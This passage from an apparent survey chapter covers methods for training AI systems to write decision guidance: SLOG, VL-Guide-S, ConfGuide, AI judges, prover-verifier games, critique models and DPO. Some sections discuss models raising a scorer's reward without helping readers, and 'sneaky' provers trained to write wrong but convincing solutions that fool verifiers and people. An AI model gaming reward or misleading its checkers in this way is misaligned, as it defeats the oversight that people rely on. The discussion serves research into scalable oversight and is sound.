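Micro F1 pools the decisions on all 14 labels. Macro F1 averages the 14 separate scores, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. The 2026 version tests R2Gen, R2GenCMN and R2GenMamba, three captioners built for radiology. The table compares SLOG with the same captioner fine-tuned on reports alone, and separates the results by who or what judged the guidance.

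| Judge of the guidance | Captioner | Measure | Reports only | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate scorer | R2Gen (2025 version) | Average score | 0.31 | 4.26 |
| Simulated doctor | R2Gen (2025 version) | Micro F1 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Simulated doctor | R2Gen | Micro F1 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Simulated doctor | R2GenCMN | Micro F1 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Simulated doctor | R2GenMamba | Micro F1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
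| One pulmonologist | R2GenCMN | Micro F1 | 29.5 | 31.8 |

SLOG raised the surrogate's score enormously and the simulated doctor's F1 by between 0.7 and 1.9 points. The surrogate's scale is arbitrary, so the two gains can't be compared directly, but the decisions that the score was supposed to predict improved little. A general problem with this kind of training is that a model can raise the score without helping anyone, which may partly explain this result.

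Banerjee and colleagues argue that the text term prevents this. As evidence, they show that SLOG's guidance matches radiologists' reports as closely as before on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and that its average length didn't change. But BLEU is a weak check on meaning, because "there is a pleural effusion" and "there is no pleural effusion" share almost all their words.

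The gains in macro F1 were somewhat larger, between 1.0 and 2.5 points, which suggests that SLOG helped more with the rarer conditions, though not with all of them. The simulated doctor found no more than 3% of the pneumonia cases with any of the three captioners, with or without SLOG. The improvements are consistent across captioners, but they are reported without confidence intervals, and some are small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

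Another reason for caution is that the simulated doctor both supplied the ratings and judged the result. The experiment shows that the surrogate can pass on some of what this particular network responds to, but not that doctors respond to the same things.

The researchers repeated the comparison with CheXbert, a different program for labelling radiology reports. SLOG again did best on every captioner, but the size of its gain depends on the baseline. For R2Gen, micro F1 was 31.6 without any fine-tuning, 27.8 after fine-tuning on reports, and 34.4 with SLOG. More than half of SLOG's gain over fine-tuning on reports is therefore due to that fine-tuning lowering the original captioner's score.

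The 2026 version adds an experiment on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The experiment checks that SLOG can run outside radiology, but it doesn't test how doctors decide. Banerjee and colleagues also considered LLaVA, a general-purpose model for images and text. They didn't pursue it because it scored only 13.7 on micro F1 before any training, and SLOG "cannot dramatically improve" the model it starts from.

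### One pulmonologist

The 2026 version also reports the only test of SLOG on a person. A pulmonologist with three years of clinical experience read guidance for 55 X-ray studies, written once by SLOG and once by the same captioner fine-tuned on reports alone. The texts came in random order, without saying which model had written them. With 14 labels per study, this gives 770 decisions for each model.

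| | Reports only | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked as present | 36 | 46 |
| Missed | 64 | 54 |
| False alarms | 108 | 143 |
| Correctly marked as absent | 562 | 527 |
| Correct decisions, out of 770 | 598 | 573 |
| Micro F1 | 29.5 | 31.8 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that SLOG improved the decisions. But the pulmonologist made 25 fewer correct decisions with SLOG, and accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.4%. The two measures give different results because F1 does not count the conditions that the reader correctly marks as absent, which account for most of the correct decisions.

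Accuracy isn't obviously the better measure here, because a reader who marked everything as absent would be right 87% of the time and would be useless. The comparison should depend on how much harm each error does. One of the 14 labels is "no finding", where a false alarm means calling an abnormal scan clear. On the other labels, SLOG's guidance led to 13 fewer misses and 37 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems reasonable for edema. For lung lesions, SLOG led to one more correct detection and ten more false alarms, each of which could send a healthy patient for further scans. The researchers note that most of SLOG's errors come from over-detection, and that doctors often consider this the safer mistake.

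All of these results come from one pulmonologist. The paper gives bootstrap intervals, which estimate how much a result might change with a different sample of cases, and the two models' intervals overlap for every label. The pulmonologist also read two texts about each study, so the first may have influenced the second reading. The description of the test mentions only the reports, so it is unclear whether the pulmonologist saw the scans. The test also had no condition without guidance, so even if SLOG's text is better than the alternative, the test can't show that a doctor does better with it than alone.

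The researchers also chose the studies so that every label would appear, which makes rare conditions more common in the sample than in a hospital. Among ordinary patients, SLOG's extra false alarms would matter more and its extra detections would matter less.

### The claim about factuality

Neither part of SLOG's loss directly rewards factuality, although Banerjee and colleagues write that SLOG "directly maximizes factuality". The text term rewards the captioner for giving a high probability to a radiologist's words, and it treats an error in "no" much like an error in any other word. The surrogate's term rewards embeddings that predict correct decisions. True statements often lead to correct decisions, but a text can be wrong about the heart and still lead the reader to diagnose edema correctly. A true statement about an old rib fracture may add nothing to the reward if it doesn't change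 any diagnosis.

There is some evidence that SLOG makes the text more accurate as a side effect. In the CheXbert evaluation, all three captioners had higher precision with SLOG than with fine-tuning on reports. R2GenCMN's precision, for example, rose from 42.0% to 44.7%. But this still leaves more than half of the positive labels wrong, and in the pulmonologist's evaluation precision fell slightly, from 25.0% to 24.3%. To maximise factuality directly, a method would need to check the statements in the guidance against the scan, which SLOG does not do.

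The surrogate can instead reward text that states the answer, as an example from the January 2025 version shows. The patient's report mentions streaky shadows at the base of the lungs, and its impression attributes them to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. SLOG's guidance says that the shadows "likely reflect areas of atelectasis", which the other two captioners' texts don't mention. Banerjee and colleagues count this as a success, because SLOG's captioner had never trained on impressions. But atelectasis is one of the 14 labels that the doctor has to decide on. Because the surrogate rewards correct decisions, it is likely to give high scores to text that states the answer, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

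### A scorer for blind and low-vision users

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, built VL-Guide-S, a scorer that rates how useful a model's guidance would be to a blind person. The person photographs a street or a room and asks, for instance, how to reach a shop. The model describes the scene, names the obstacles and gives directions. This goes further than guidance for a doctor, because it tells the user which way to walk.

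The researchers first interviewed eight blind or low-vision people, six in the first round and four in the second. The participants preferred a fixed format, with a short overview followed by details. They wanted directions and distances in steps or metres, and found general warnings to watch out for cars of little use.

Eight people can't rate thousands of texts, so the researchers turned these preferences into criteria for sighted raters. For the test data, 25 sighted people scored texts on seven criteria, including the accuracy of directions and distances, safety, and whether the text contained everything the user needed. The training data for the part of the scorer that specialises in blind users' needs came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored about 1,570 texts on the same criteria.

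Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers attach a small output layer to a model for images and text, and train them together to predict people's ratings of ordinary image captions. If $r_i$ is the predicted rating and $h_i$ the real one, they minimise $\sum_i(r_i-h_i)^2$. In the second stage they freeze the model, take its embedding $z_i$ of each text and image, and predict the vector of scores $y_i$ by ridge regression:

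$$\min_{W,b}\sum_i\lVert y_i-(Wz_i+b)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression on embeddings with thousands of numbers could fit 1,570 examples almost perfectly by chance and fail on new ones. The two-stage design works well when ratings are scarce because the large model learns what a good description looks like from plentiful general data, and only a simple layer has to learn from the small specialised set. More complicated layers did little better in the researchers' tests. On a general benchmark, a small neural network reached 88.6% accuracy and ridge regression reached 87.2%.

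The scorer is also fast because it outputs a number without writing out its reasoning. A language model acting as judge took 90 hours to score 14,000 captions, while VL-Guide-S took about two hours, a 97.8% reduction. This speed matters because the scorer has to rate text throughout a training run.

VL-Guide-S's agreement with people depends on who is rating. Kendall's tau measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of items, from −100 for opposite orders to 100 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relation. On two collections of ordinary captions rated by people, one version of VL-Guide-S reached 59.3 and 39.5. If there are no ties, it put about 80% and 70% of caption pairs in the same order as people did.

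Agreement with blind users is much harder to achieve. Kim and colleagues tested seven existing scorers, all smaller than VL-Guide-S, against the blind participants' own ratings, and tau ranged from −5 to 10. Several of these scorers had exceeded 50 on ordinary captions. Training the best of the seven on 11,200 further pairs that contrasted structured with unstructured text raised its agreement only from 10.1 to 10.3, so the researchers built VL-Guide-S on larger models. They say that it aligns strongly with both sighted and blind people's judgments, but acknowledge that its performance on their own specialised data remains limited.

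The sighted raters may be part of the problem. In an earlier step, pairs of sighted people judged whether a blind person would plausibly make a given request, and agreed 62% of the time. Most raters accepted between 60% and 80% of the requests. Two people who each accepted 70% at random would agree 58% of the time, so the raters had little shared idea of what a blind person would ask.

GPT-4o mini may add errors of its own when it scores the training texts. Kim and colleagues noticed that models often give clock directions from the point of view of the image instead of the user, writing "8 o'clock" for something at 10 o'clock. If GPT-4o mini makes the same mistake, the scorer will learn to give wrong directions high scores. No participant walked anywhere using the texts, so the ratings measure opinions of the guidance, and nobody knows how well they predict safe arrival.

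### How many ratings a scorer needs

Banerjee and colleagues tested how SLOG depends on the amount of rated data. They trained the simulated doctor and the surrogate on 1%, 5% or 10% of the training cases and used the result to fine-tune R2GenCMN.

| Share of cases with labels | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reports only) | 31.34 | 19.12 |
| 1% | 31.89 | 19.72 |
| 5% | 32.06 | 20.12 |
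| 10% | 32.04 | 20.25 |

With 1% of the cases, SLOG achieves more than three quarters of its full gain in micro F1 and about half of its full gain in macro F1. That 1% is 100 X-rays, or 1,400 separate decisions, for every 10,000 X-rays in the training set.

One explanation is that the surrogate learns quickly. Another is that its accuracy hardly matters, and almost any extra term in the loss would help a little, perhaps by making the captioner mention more conditions. The paper doesn't include a control with shuffled ratings, which would help distinguish the two. If a surrogate trained on shuffled ratings produced the same gain, the ratings could not be the reason for it.

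The 1% figure is also too optimistic for real doctors. The simulated doctor always makes the same decision given the same scan and text, whereas real doctors differ from one another. Suppose 60% of doctors decide correctly with the average text, and this share varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of a single decision is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and differences between texts contribute only 0.1² = 0.01 to that. A perfect scorer would then explain about 4% of the variation in single decisions, and the rest would be noise from differences between doctors.

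The formula for comparing two proportions gives a rough idea of how many decisions this takes. Suppose half the texts give the exact location of a shadow and half don't, each decision is about a different scan, and doctors are right 60% of the time on average.

| Effect of giving the location | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|
| 10 points (55% to 65%) | 745 |
| 5 points (57.5% to 62.5%) | 3,000 |
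| 2 points (59% to 61%) | 19,000 |

The same decisions can be used to estimate the effects of several features of the text at once, if the features vary independently. But a good scorer also has to learn when each feature helps. For example, giving the location may help with a faint shadow but distract from an enlarged heart. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects takes roughly 3,000 decisions, about four times as many as detecting a 10-point effect overall.

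Developers can reduce these numbers by choosing which texts people rate. Banerjee and colleagues plan to do this with active learning, which selects the examples that would teach the scorer the most. Embeddings that already capture the right features also help, as in the second stage of VL-Guide-S. Even so, a scorer trained on real decisions probably needs thousands of them. The 21,263 decisions that Shu and colleagues collected would be enough to detect effects of about 2 points. SLOG's pulmonologist made 770 decisions with each text, but one person's decisions on 55 studies are far too few to train a scorer for doctors in general.

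## Using another model in place of the decision maker

Training a surrogate scorer takes thousands of human decisions. Developers can avoid collecting them by using another model in place of the decision maker. They can ask a language model which of two texts is better, prompt a model to make the decision, or test whether a weaker model can find the correct answer using the text.

| Stand-in | What it measures | What it assumes about people |
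|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Which text a language model prefers | They decide better with the texts that the model prefers |
| Model prompted to act as the decision maker | Whether the model decides correctly after reading the text | They gain from the same texts as the model |
| Weaker model that has to tell right from wrong | Whether a reader of limited ability can follow and check the text | They get lost, and get fooled, where the weaker model does |

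A stand-in doesn't have to match people's accuracy. To label preference pairs correctly, it only has to rank texts the way people's decisions would. Let $P_M(y\mid x,e)$ be the probability that the stand-in reaches the right answer $y$ about case $x$ with guidance $e$, and $P_H(y\mid x,e)$ the same probability for people. For two texts $e_1$ and $e_2$, the requirement is

$$P_M(y\mid x,e_1)>P_M(y\mid x,e_2)\iff P_H(y\mid x,e_1)>P_H(y\mid x,e_2)$$

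Suppose doctors read an X-ray correctly 60% of the time with one text and 50% with the other. A model that scores 80% and 70% with the same texts still correctly labels the first as better. A model that scores 95% with both is useless as a stand-in, because it can read the X-ray without the guidance and its scores don't show which text is better.

### AI judges

An AI judge is the stand-in that takes the least compute, since each label needs only one short prompt. But it replaces a rater rather than a decision maker, so its labels have the same weaknesses as ratings by readers and experts.

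Shu and colleagues used the language model Qwen 3.6 as a judge in their task, where people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a social media post. The guidance lists features to look for, and its wording can hint at the answer. For example, one AI-written post contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". Guidance can suggest a human author by pointing to the phrase's informal, emotive words, or an AI by pointing to its neatly balanced contrast.

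For AI-written posts, the judge chose the text that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases. The candidate texts were already biased this way, because the models that wrote them tended to point out signs of human authorship in any post, and the judge's choices strengthened the bias. People who read guidance from a model trained on these preferences recognised only 45.7% of the AI-written posts.

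Developers could give the judge the correct answer, so that it can reject guidance that points to a wrong one. This would probably fix the bias towards human-written text, but the judge might then favor whichever text reveals the answer most clearly.

### Models prompted to act as the decision maker

Developers can check a model's decisions against the truth, so its usefulness as a stand-in depends on whether the same cases are hard for it and for people, not on which writing it prefers. When Shu and colleagues prompted a model to act as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. If both had these accuracies on the same set of posts, they would disagree on at least 25% of decisions, and on about 49% if their mistakes were unrelated.

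Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI-written text, in which case the guidance would have helped it little. People reached 55.1% with guidance trained on such synthetic decisions and 63.7% with guidance trained on real ones.

Part of the mismatch may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. That is the claim in the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). If it holds for this kind of decision, the model as it was before post-training might be a more realistic participant.

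### MedGellan

Medical studies have used prompted models to evaluate guidance as well as to train the models that write it. In *MedGellan*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) generated guidance without fine-tuning. They prompted Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, with a patient's emergency department triage note and then with a chest radiology report. They instructed the model to form a first suspicion from the note, adjust it using the report, and summarise the result. They call this "Bayesian-inspired", but the model doesn't calculate probabilities.

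Four language models stood in for the physician and predicted the diagnoses recorded at discharge for 1,366 admissions. The table gives micro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the broadest level of diagnosis codes.

| Simulated physician | Triage note | Note and radiology report | Guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
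| Qwen2 72B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

All four models did best with the guidance, mainly because they found more of the diagnoses. But three of them did worse with the note and the radiology report than with the note alone (middle column), and the fourth did not improve. This is a reason to doubt that the models behave like physicians, who would rarely get worse at diagnosing chest conditions after reading a report on the patient's chest.

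In the second row, Llama 3 70B wrote the guidance and then took the physician's place. It had the same information in both of the last two columns, but did better when it first wrote a summary for itself. Language models often answer more accurately when they write out intermediate reasoning, so this gain may have little to do with guidance for people.

Under the prompt, the guidance must not give a final diagnosis, but it must list the most probable concerns with confidence levels, such as "high likelihood of X". No human physician took part. The simulated physician sees only the guidance, so it can convert the most probable concerns into codes without judging the case.

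### ConfGuide

ConfGuide, which Banerjee and colleagues introduced in April 2026, also avoids fine-tuning. It works in four steps:

1. A pretrained classifier gives a chest X-ray a score for each of 14 labels.
2. A statistical procedure sets a threshold, and ConfGuide flags every label that scores above it.
3. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, writes two or three sentences for and two or three against each flagged label.
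4. The doctor sees the scan and the arguments, and accepts or rejects each flag.

The arguments on both sides are meant to keep doctors from simply trusting the flags. The prompt tells MedGemma not to invent evidence for a side the image doesn't support, and to name the most likely alternative explanation.

Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, took the doctor's place on 500 scans with 1,392 true findings in total. Banerjee and colleagues compared the models' decisions with and without the arguments. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

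| Who reviews the flags | True findings accepted | False alarms accepted | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all flags accepted) | 905 | 2,724 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, scan only | 773 | 1,120 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, scan and guidance | 827 | 1,040 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scan only | 871 | 1,852 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scan and guidance | 843 | 1,210 | 48.9 |

Banerjee and colleagues stress the improvement over accepting all flags, which is 14.7 points for GPT-4o-mini. But 11 of those points come from having a second model look at the scan, even without guidance, and the guidance adds the other 3.7. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the guidance adds 6.6 of the 12.9 points.

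With the guidance, GPT-4o-mini accepted more true findings and fewer false alarms, which is an improvement however misses and false alarms are weighted. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected about 640 more false alarms but also 28 more true findings, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

Results were poor for some conditions. Without guidance, each model accepted 63 of the 78 cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs. With guidance, GPT-4o-mini accepted 31 and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 44, so the arguments against edema seem to have led both models away from correct decisions. For three other labels, including an enlarged heart, both models accepted every flag with guidance. GPT-4o-mini had rejected some of those flags when it saw only the scan, so part of its improvement came from agreeing with the classifier more often.

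In a pilot, two clinicians made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report that the guidance helped with some conditions and failed with a minority, but they give no figures and call for a larger study.

### What a missed-finding rate of 43% guarantees

ConfGuide uses a statistical procedure called conformal risk control. The procedure uses a calibration set of scans with known diagnoses to choose a threshold that keeps an average error below a target. The error is the false negative rate, the share of a patient's conditions that ConfGuide fails to flag. If a patient has edema, an enlarged heart and a fracture, and ConfGuide flags the first two, the rate for that patient is one third.

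ConfGuide flags a label when its score exceeds $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means more flags. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the false negative rate for calibration scan $i$, $n$ is the number of scans and $\alpha$ is the target, the procedure picks

$$\hat\lambda=\min\left\{\lambda:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}$$

The added 1 is a safety margin for the worst case, in which ConfGuide misses everything for the next patient. With 202 calibration scans and a target of 45%, the average rate on those scans has to be 44.7% or lower. If new scans come from the same population, the expected rate on them is at most 45%. The rate on the test scans was 43.07%, which met the target.

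But the target is very loose. On average, ConfGuide leaves 43% of a patient's conditions unflagged. It marks unflagged labels as absent, and the doctor can't review them. ConfGuide flags 7.3 of the 14 labels on average, and flagging that many at random would miss about 48% of conditions. This also departs from the principle of learning to guide, since the classifier alone decides almost half of the labels.

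A stricter target would require far more flags, as the calibration scans show.

| Target | Share of conditions missed | Labels flagged, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 9.3% | 11.6 |
| 35–40% | 31.8% | 8.5 |
| 45–55% | 43.4% | 7.3 |
| 65–70% | 49.8% | 4.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues chose 45% after looking at these results, because the missed rate stayed constant over the widest range of targets there. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for a target fixed in advance. Stability is also an odd reason to accept a rate of missed diagnoses, since a hospital would start from the rate it can tolerate. If that were 10%, this classifier would have to flag nearly everything, and the guidance would no longer be short.

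The guarantee covers an average over patients and conditions, and in this case ConfGuide missed acute conditions less often than the average suggests. Of the 487 findings it missed on the test scans, 228 were support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. It missed only 2 of 11 cases of pneumonia and 1 of 9 cases of pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by leaked air. With a different classifier, acute conditions could be missed more often than average at the same 43% average miss rate.

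The guarantee also does not cover the doctor's decision. ConfGuide flagged eight of the nine pneumothorax cases, but both simulated doctors rejected all eight when given its guidance. Without guidance, Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted two of them.

### Weaker readers and prover-verifier games

A strong model makes a poor stand-in for the decision maker because it can reach the answer without the guidance. A much weaker model avoids this problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with solutions to grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely it is to be correct. The goal is to train the prover to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and to train the verifier to give low scores to wrong solutions from any similar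 prover.

The prover has two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role it should write correct and convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong and convincing ones. Each round starts by training a new verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against that verifier. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch, the reward is

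$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if it is correct and -0.8 if it is wrong. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions where the previous one was weak, so the helpful prover can't rely for long on tricks that only look convincing.

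The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not get harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

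They then asked 75 paid contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected about 16,000 judgments. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and then largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them. When they trained it with the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, the contractors checked its solutions only about as accurately as the starting model's, but it solved many more problems.

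Contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, which suggests that solutions that fool a small model also fool people. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

The prover from the game wrote readable solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. A solver is trained to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiments with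 older, smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translator 56.9% and a prover from the ordinary game 22.3%.

Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of that gap. They did not test the translations with people, so it is unknown whether a person would find them easier to check.

The split would suit guidance well, since one model could work out what is wrong with a patient and another could learn to explain the scan to a student. But the game would need adapting, because a maths solution states an answer for the reader to accept or reject, while guidance leaves the answer open. The small model would instead make the diagnosis from the scan and the guidance, and a sneaky writer would try to mislead it. This would work only if the small model's weaknesses resemble those of the intended readers. A weak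 image model may miss a faint shadow that a student sees easily but can't interpret, and a writer trained with that model would learn to point out the shadow rather than explain it.

### Critique models

Critiques are guidance for a person deciding whether an answer is good. Researchers can test critiques without relying on opinions by planting an error in the answer and checking whether people find it.

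In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked people to list the flaws in new summaries, some of which contained a deliberate, well-hidden error. People who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted error 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. The help did not make people careless, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's critiques valid, against 73% for the unassisted group.

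Saunders and colleagues also found that the models could detect more flaws than they could explain. The researchers selected among a model's own answers using either its yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer had flaws or the severity of the flaw identified in its written critique. The yes-or-no judgment picked better answers, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This is another reason not to score guidance by the model's internal knowledge, since some of that knowledge may never appear in the guidance.

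In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned from these ratings through RLHF.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. This supports leaving the final decision to a person, although contractors with CriticGPT still reported more imaginary bugs than contractors without it.

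The planted bugs also improved the training signal. Raters agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. GPT-4 graded the critics in that comparison in place of the contractors. An AI judge may also benefit from having a known fact to check each text against.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. When a second reviewer checked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they found a serious problem in 6% of cases. The difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped the reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average.

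McAleese and colleagues wanted better reviews so that they could train better models. They assumed that better reviews would lead to better models but did not test this, because a proper comparison would have meant training models with and without the critic's help. They point out that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Checks to run before relying on a stand-in

The small verifier's scores carried over to people to some extent, and the synthetic participant's decisions carried over poorly. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why, so developers need to test each stand-in on their own task. The following checks compare it with a modest number of human decisions:

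1. Compare the stand-in with people on cases without guidance, and look at the kinds of error as well as the total. In the data of Shu and colleagues, people were right about 61.2% of human-written posts and 41.2% of AI-written ones. A stand-in that was right half the time but suspected AI everywhere would need different guidance.
2. Give each case the guidance for another case. If the stand-in decides just as well, it isn't using the text.
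3. Write some misleading guidance and compare how often people and the stand-in follow it. A model that ignores bad advice can't warn developers about text that leads people astray.
4. Run the stand-in many times on the same case. If 70% of doctors see pneumonia with a certain text, the stand-in should too in about 70% of runs. Many models give nearly the same answer every time.
5. Compare how people and the stand-in rank pairs of texts, since this is what training will use.

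Even a flawless stand-in would fall well short of perfect agreement in the last check, because a few human decisions per text give a noisy result. If each text gets four decisions and the true rates for the two texts in a pair are 60% and 50%, about 120 pairs (960 decisions) would usually be enough to distinguish a flawless stand-in from one that guesses.

Developers should repeat the comparison after fine-tuning, because the trained model will write texts unlike those in the first check. They also need a different judge for the final test. SLOG's experiments with a simulated doctor did not have one. If a stand-in fails the checks, developers can still use the human decisions to start a training set for a surrogate scorer.

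## Turning scores into preference pairs and fine-tuning on them

Once a scorer can rank pieces of guidance roughly as people's decisions would, the language model still has to learn from the ranking. The usual procedure is a cycle:

1. The model writes several pieces of guidance for each case.
2. The scorer gives each text a score.
3. Developers choose preference pairs from the scored texts.
4. They fine-tune the model on the pairs, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO).
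5. The fine-tuned model writes new guidance, and the cycle starts again.

Many projects stop after the fourth step.

### Choosing the pairs

The texts about a case have to differ, because the model learns nothing from two that say the same thing. Developers get variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a language model pick unlikely words more often. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) trained models to explain their own answers and sampled five explanations per question. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain a reward model's preferences, sampled four times per case at a fairly high temperature, and removed duplicates.

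Five texts about one scan give ten possible pairs. Admoni and colleagues used only the pair with the highest and lowest scores, which makes sense when the scorer is noisy. The table shows how often the higher-scoring text in a pair would actually be more helpful if the texts' true helpfulness and the scorer's errors were both normally distributed.

| Correlation between score and true helpfulness | Pair chosen at random | Best against worst of five |
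|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 92% |

Using all ten pairs gives the model more comparisons per scan, but on average their labels are only as reliable as those of randomly chosen pairs. This approach makes sense when the scorer is accurate and there are few cases.

A minimum score gap also removes doubtful labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the label is right 58% of the time when two scores differ by half a standard deviation, and 79% of the time when they differ by two. However, scans on which no text stands out drop out of training. Little is lost if doctors read those scans correctly anyway, but they may be the scans on which the scorer is least accurate. Developers should set the minimum by the scorer's known error rather than the spread of its scores, because even if five texts are equally good and the scorer's errors are random, the best and worst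 scores will be 2.3 standard deviations apart on average.

Length can distort the labels too. If the longer text wins most pairs, the model may simply learn to write more. Developers can pair texts of similar length, or make sure the longer text wins about half the time. In work on lists, He and colleagues put the same number of items in the preferred and rejected lists. Matching is a mistake if extra length helps readers, and only a test on people can show whether it does.

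Developers also have to choose between a fixed set of pairs and fresh samples. A fixed set needs only one round of scoring, so it works well when people supply the labels. Fresh samples work well with a fast scorer and keep the pairs close to what the model currently writes, but developers have to check the scorer against people's judgments again in each round. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) took an intermediate approach for a university class, retraining their model on new pairs after each assignment.

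All texts about one case belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the model can do well on the test by remembering the case. Shu and colleagues, for example, keep each human-written social media post on the same side as its AI rewrite.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of RLHF, which is a high score with a penalty for leaving the reference model. Let $s(x,e)$ be the score of guidance $e$ for case $x$, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The goal is

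$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}\big[s(x,e)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(e\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more heavily.

The first step is to find the model that does best on this goal. Putting both terms under one logarithm turns the goal into

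$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(e\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)\,\exp(s(x,e)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over texts, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives

$$\pi^*(e\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,e)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, the best model is $\pi^*$, which makes the divergence zero.

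Suppose the reference model writes only two texts about a scan, A and B, each half the time. 60% of doctors decide correctly with text A and 50% with text B. If the score is the share of correct decisions and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best model makes A $e^{0.1/0.1}=2.7$ times as likely as B, so it writes A 73% of the time. It writes A 55% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.02.

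With real guidance nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the score:

$$s(x,e)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(e\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

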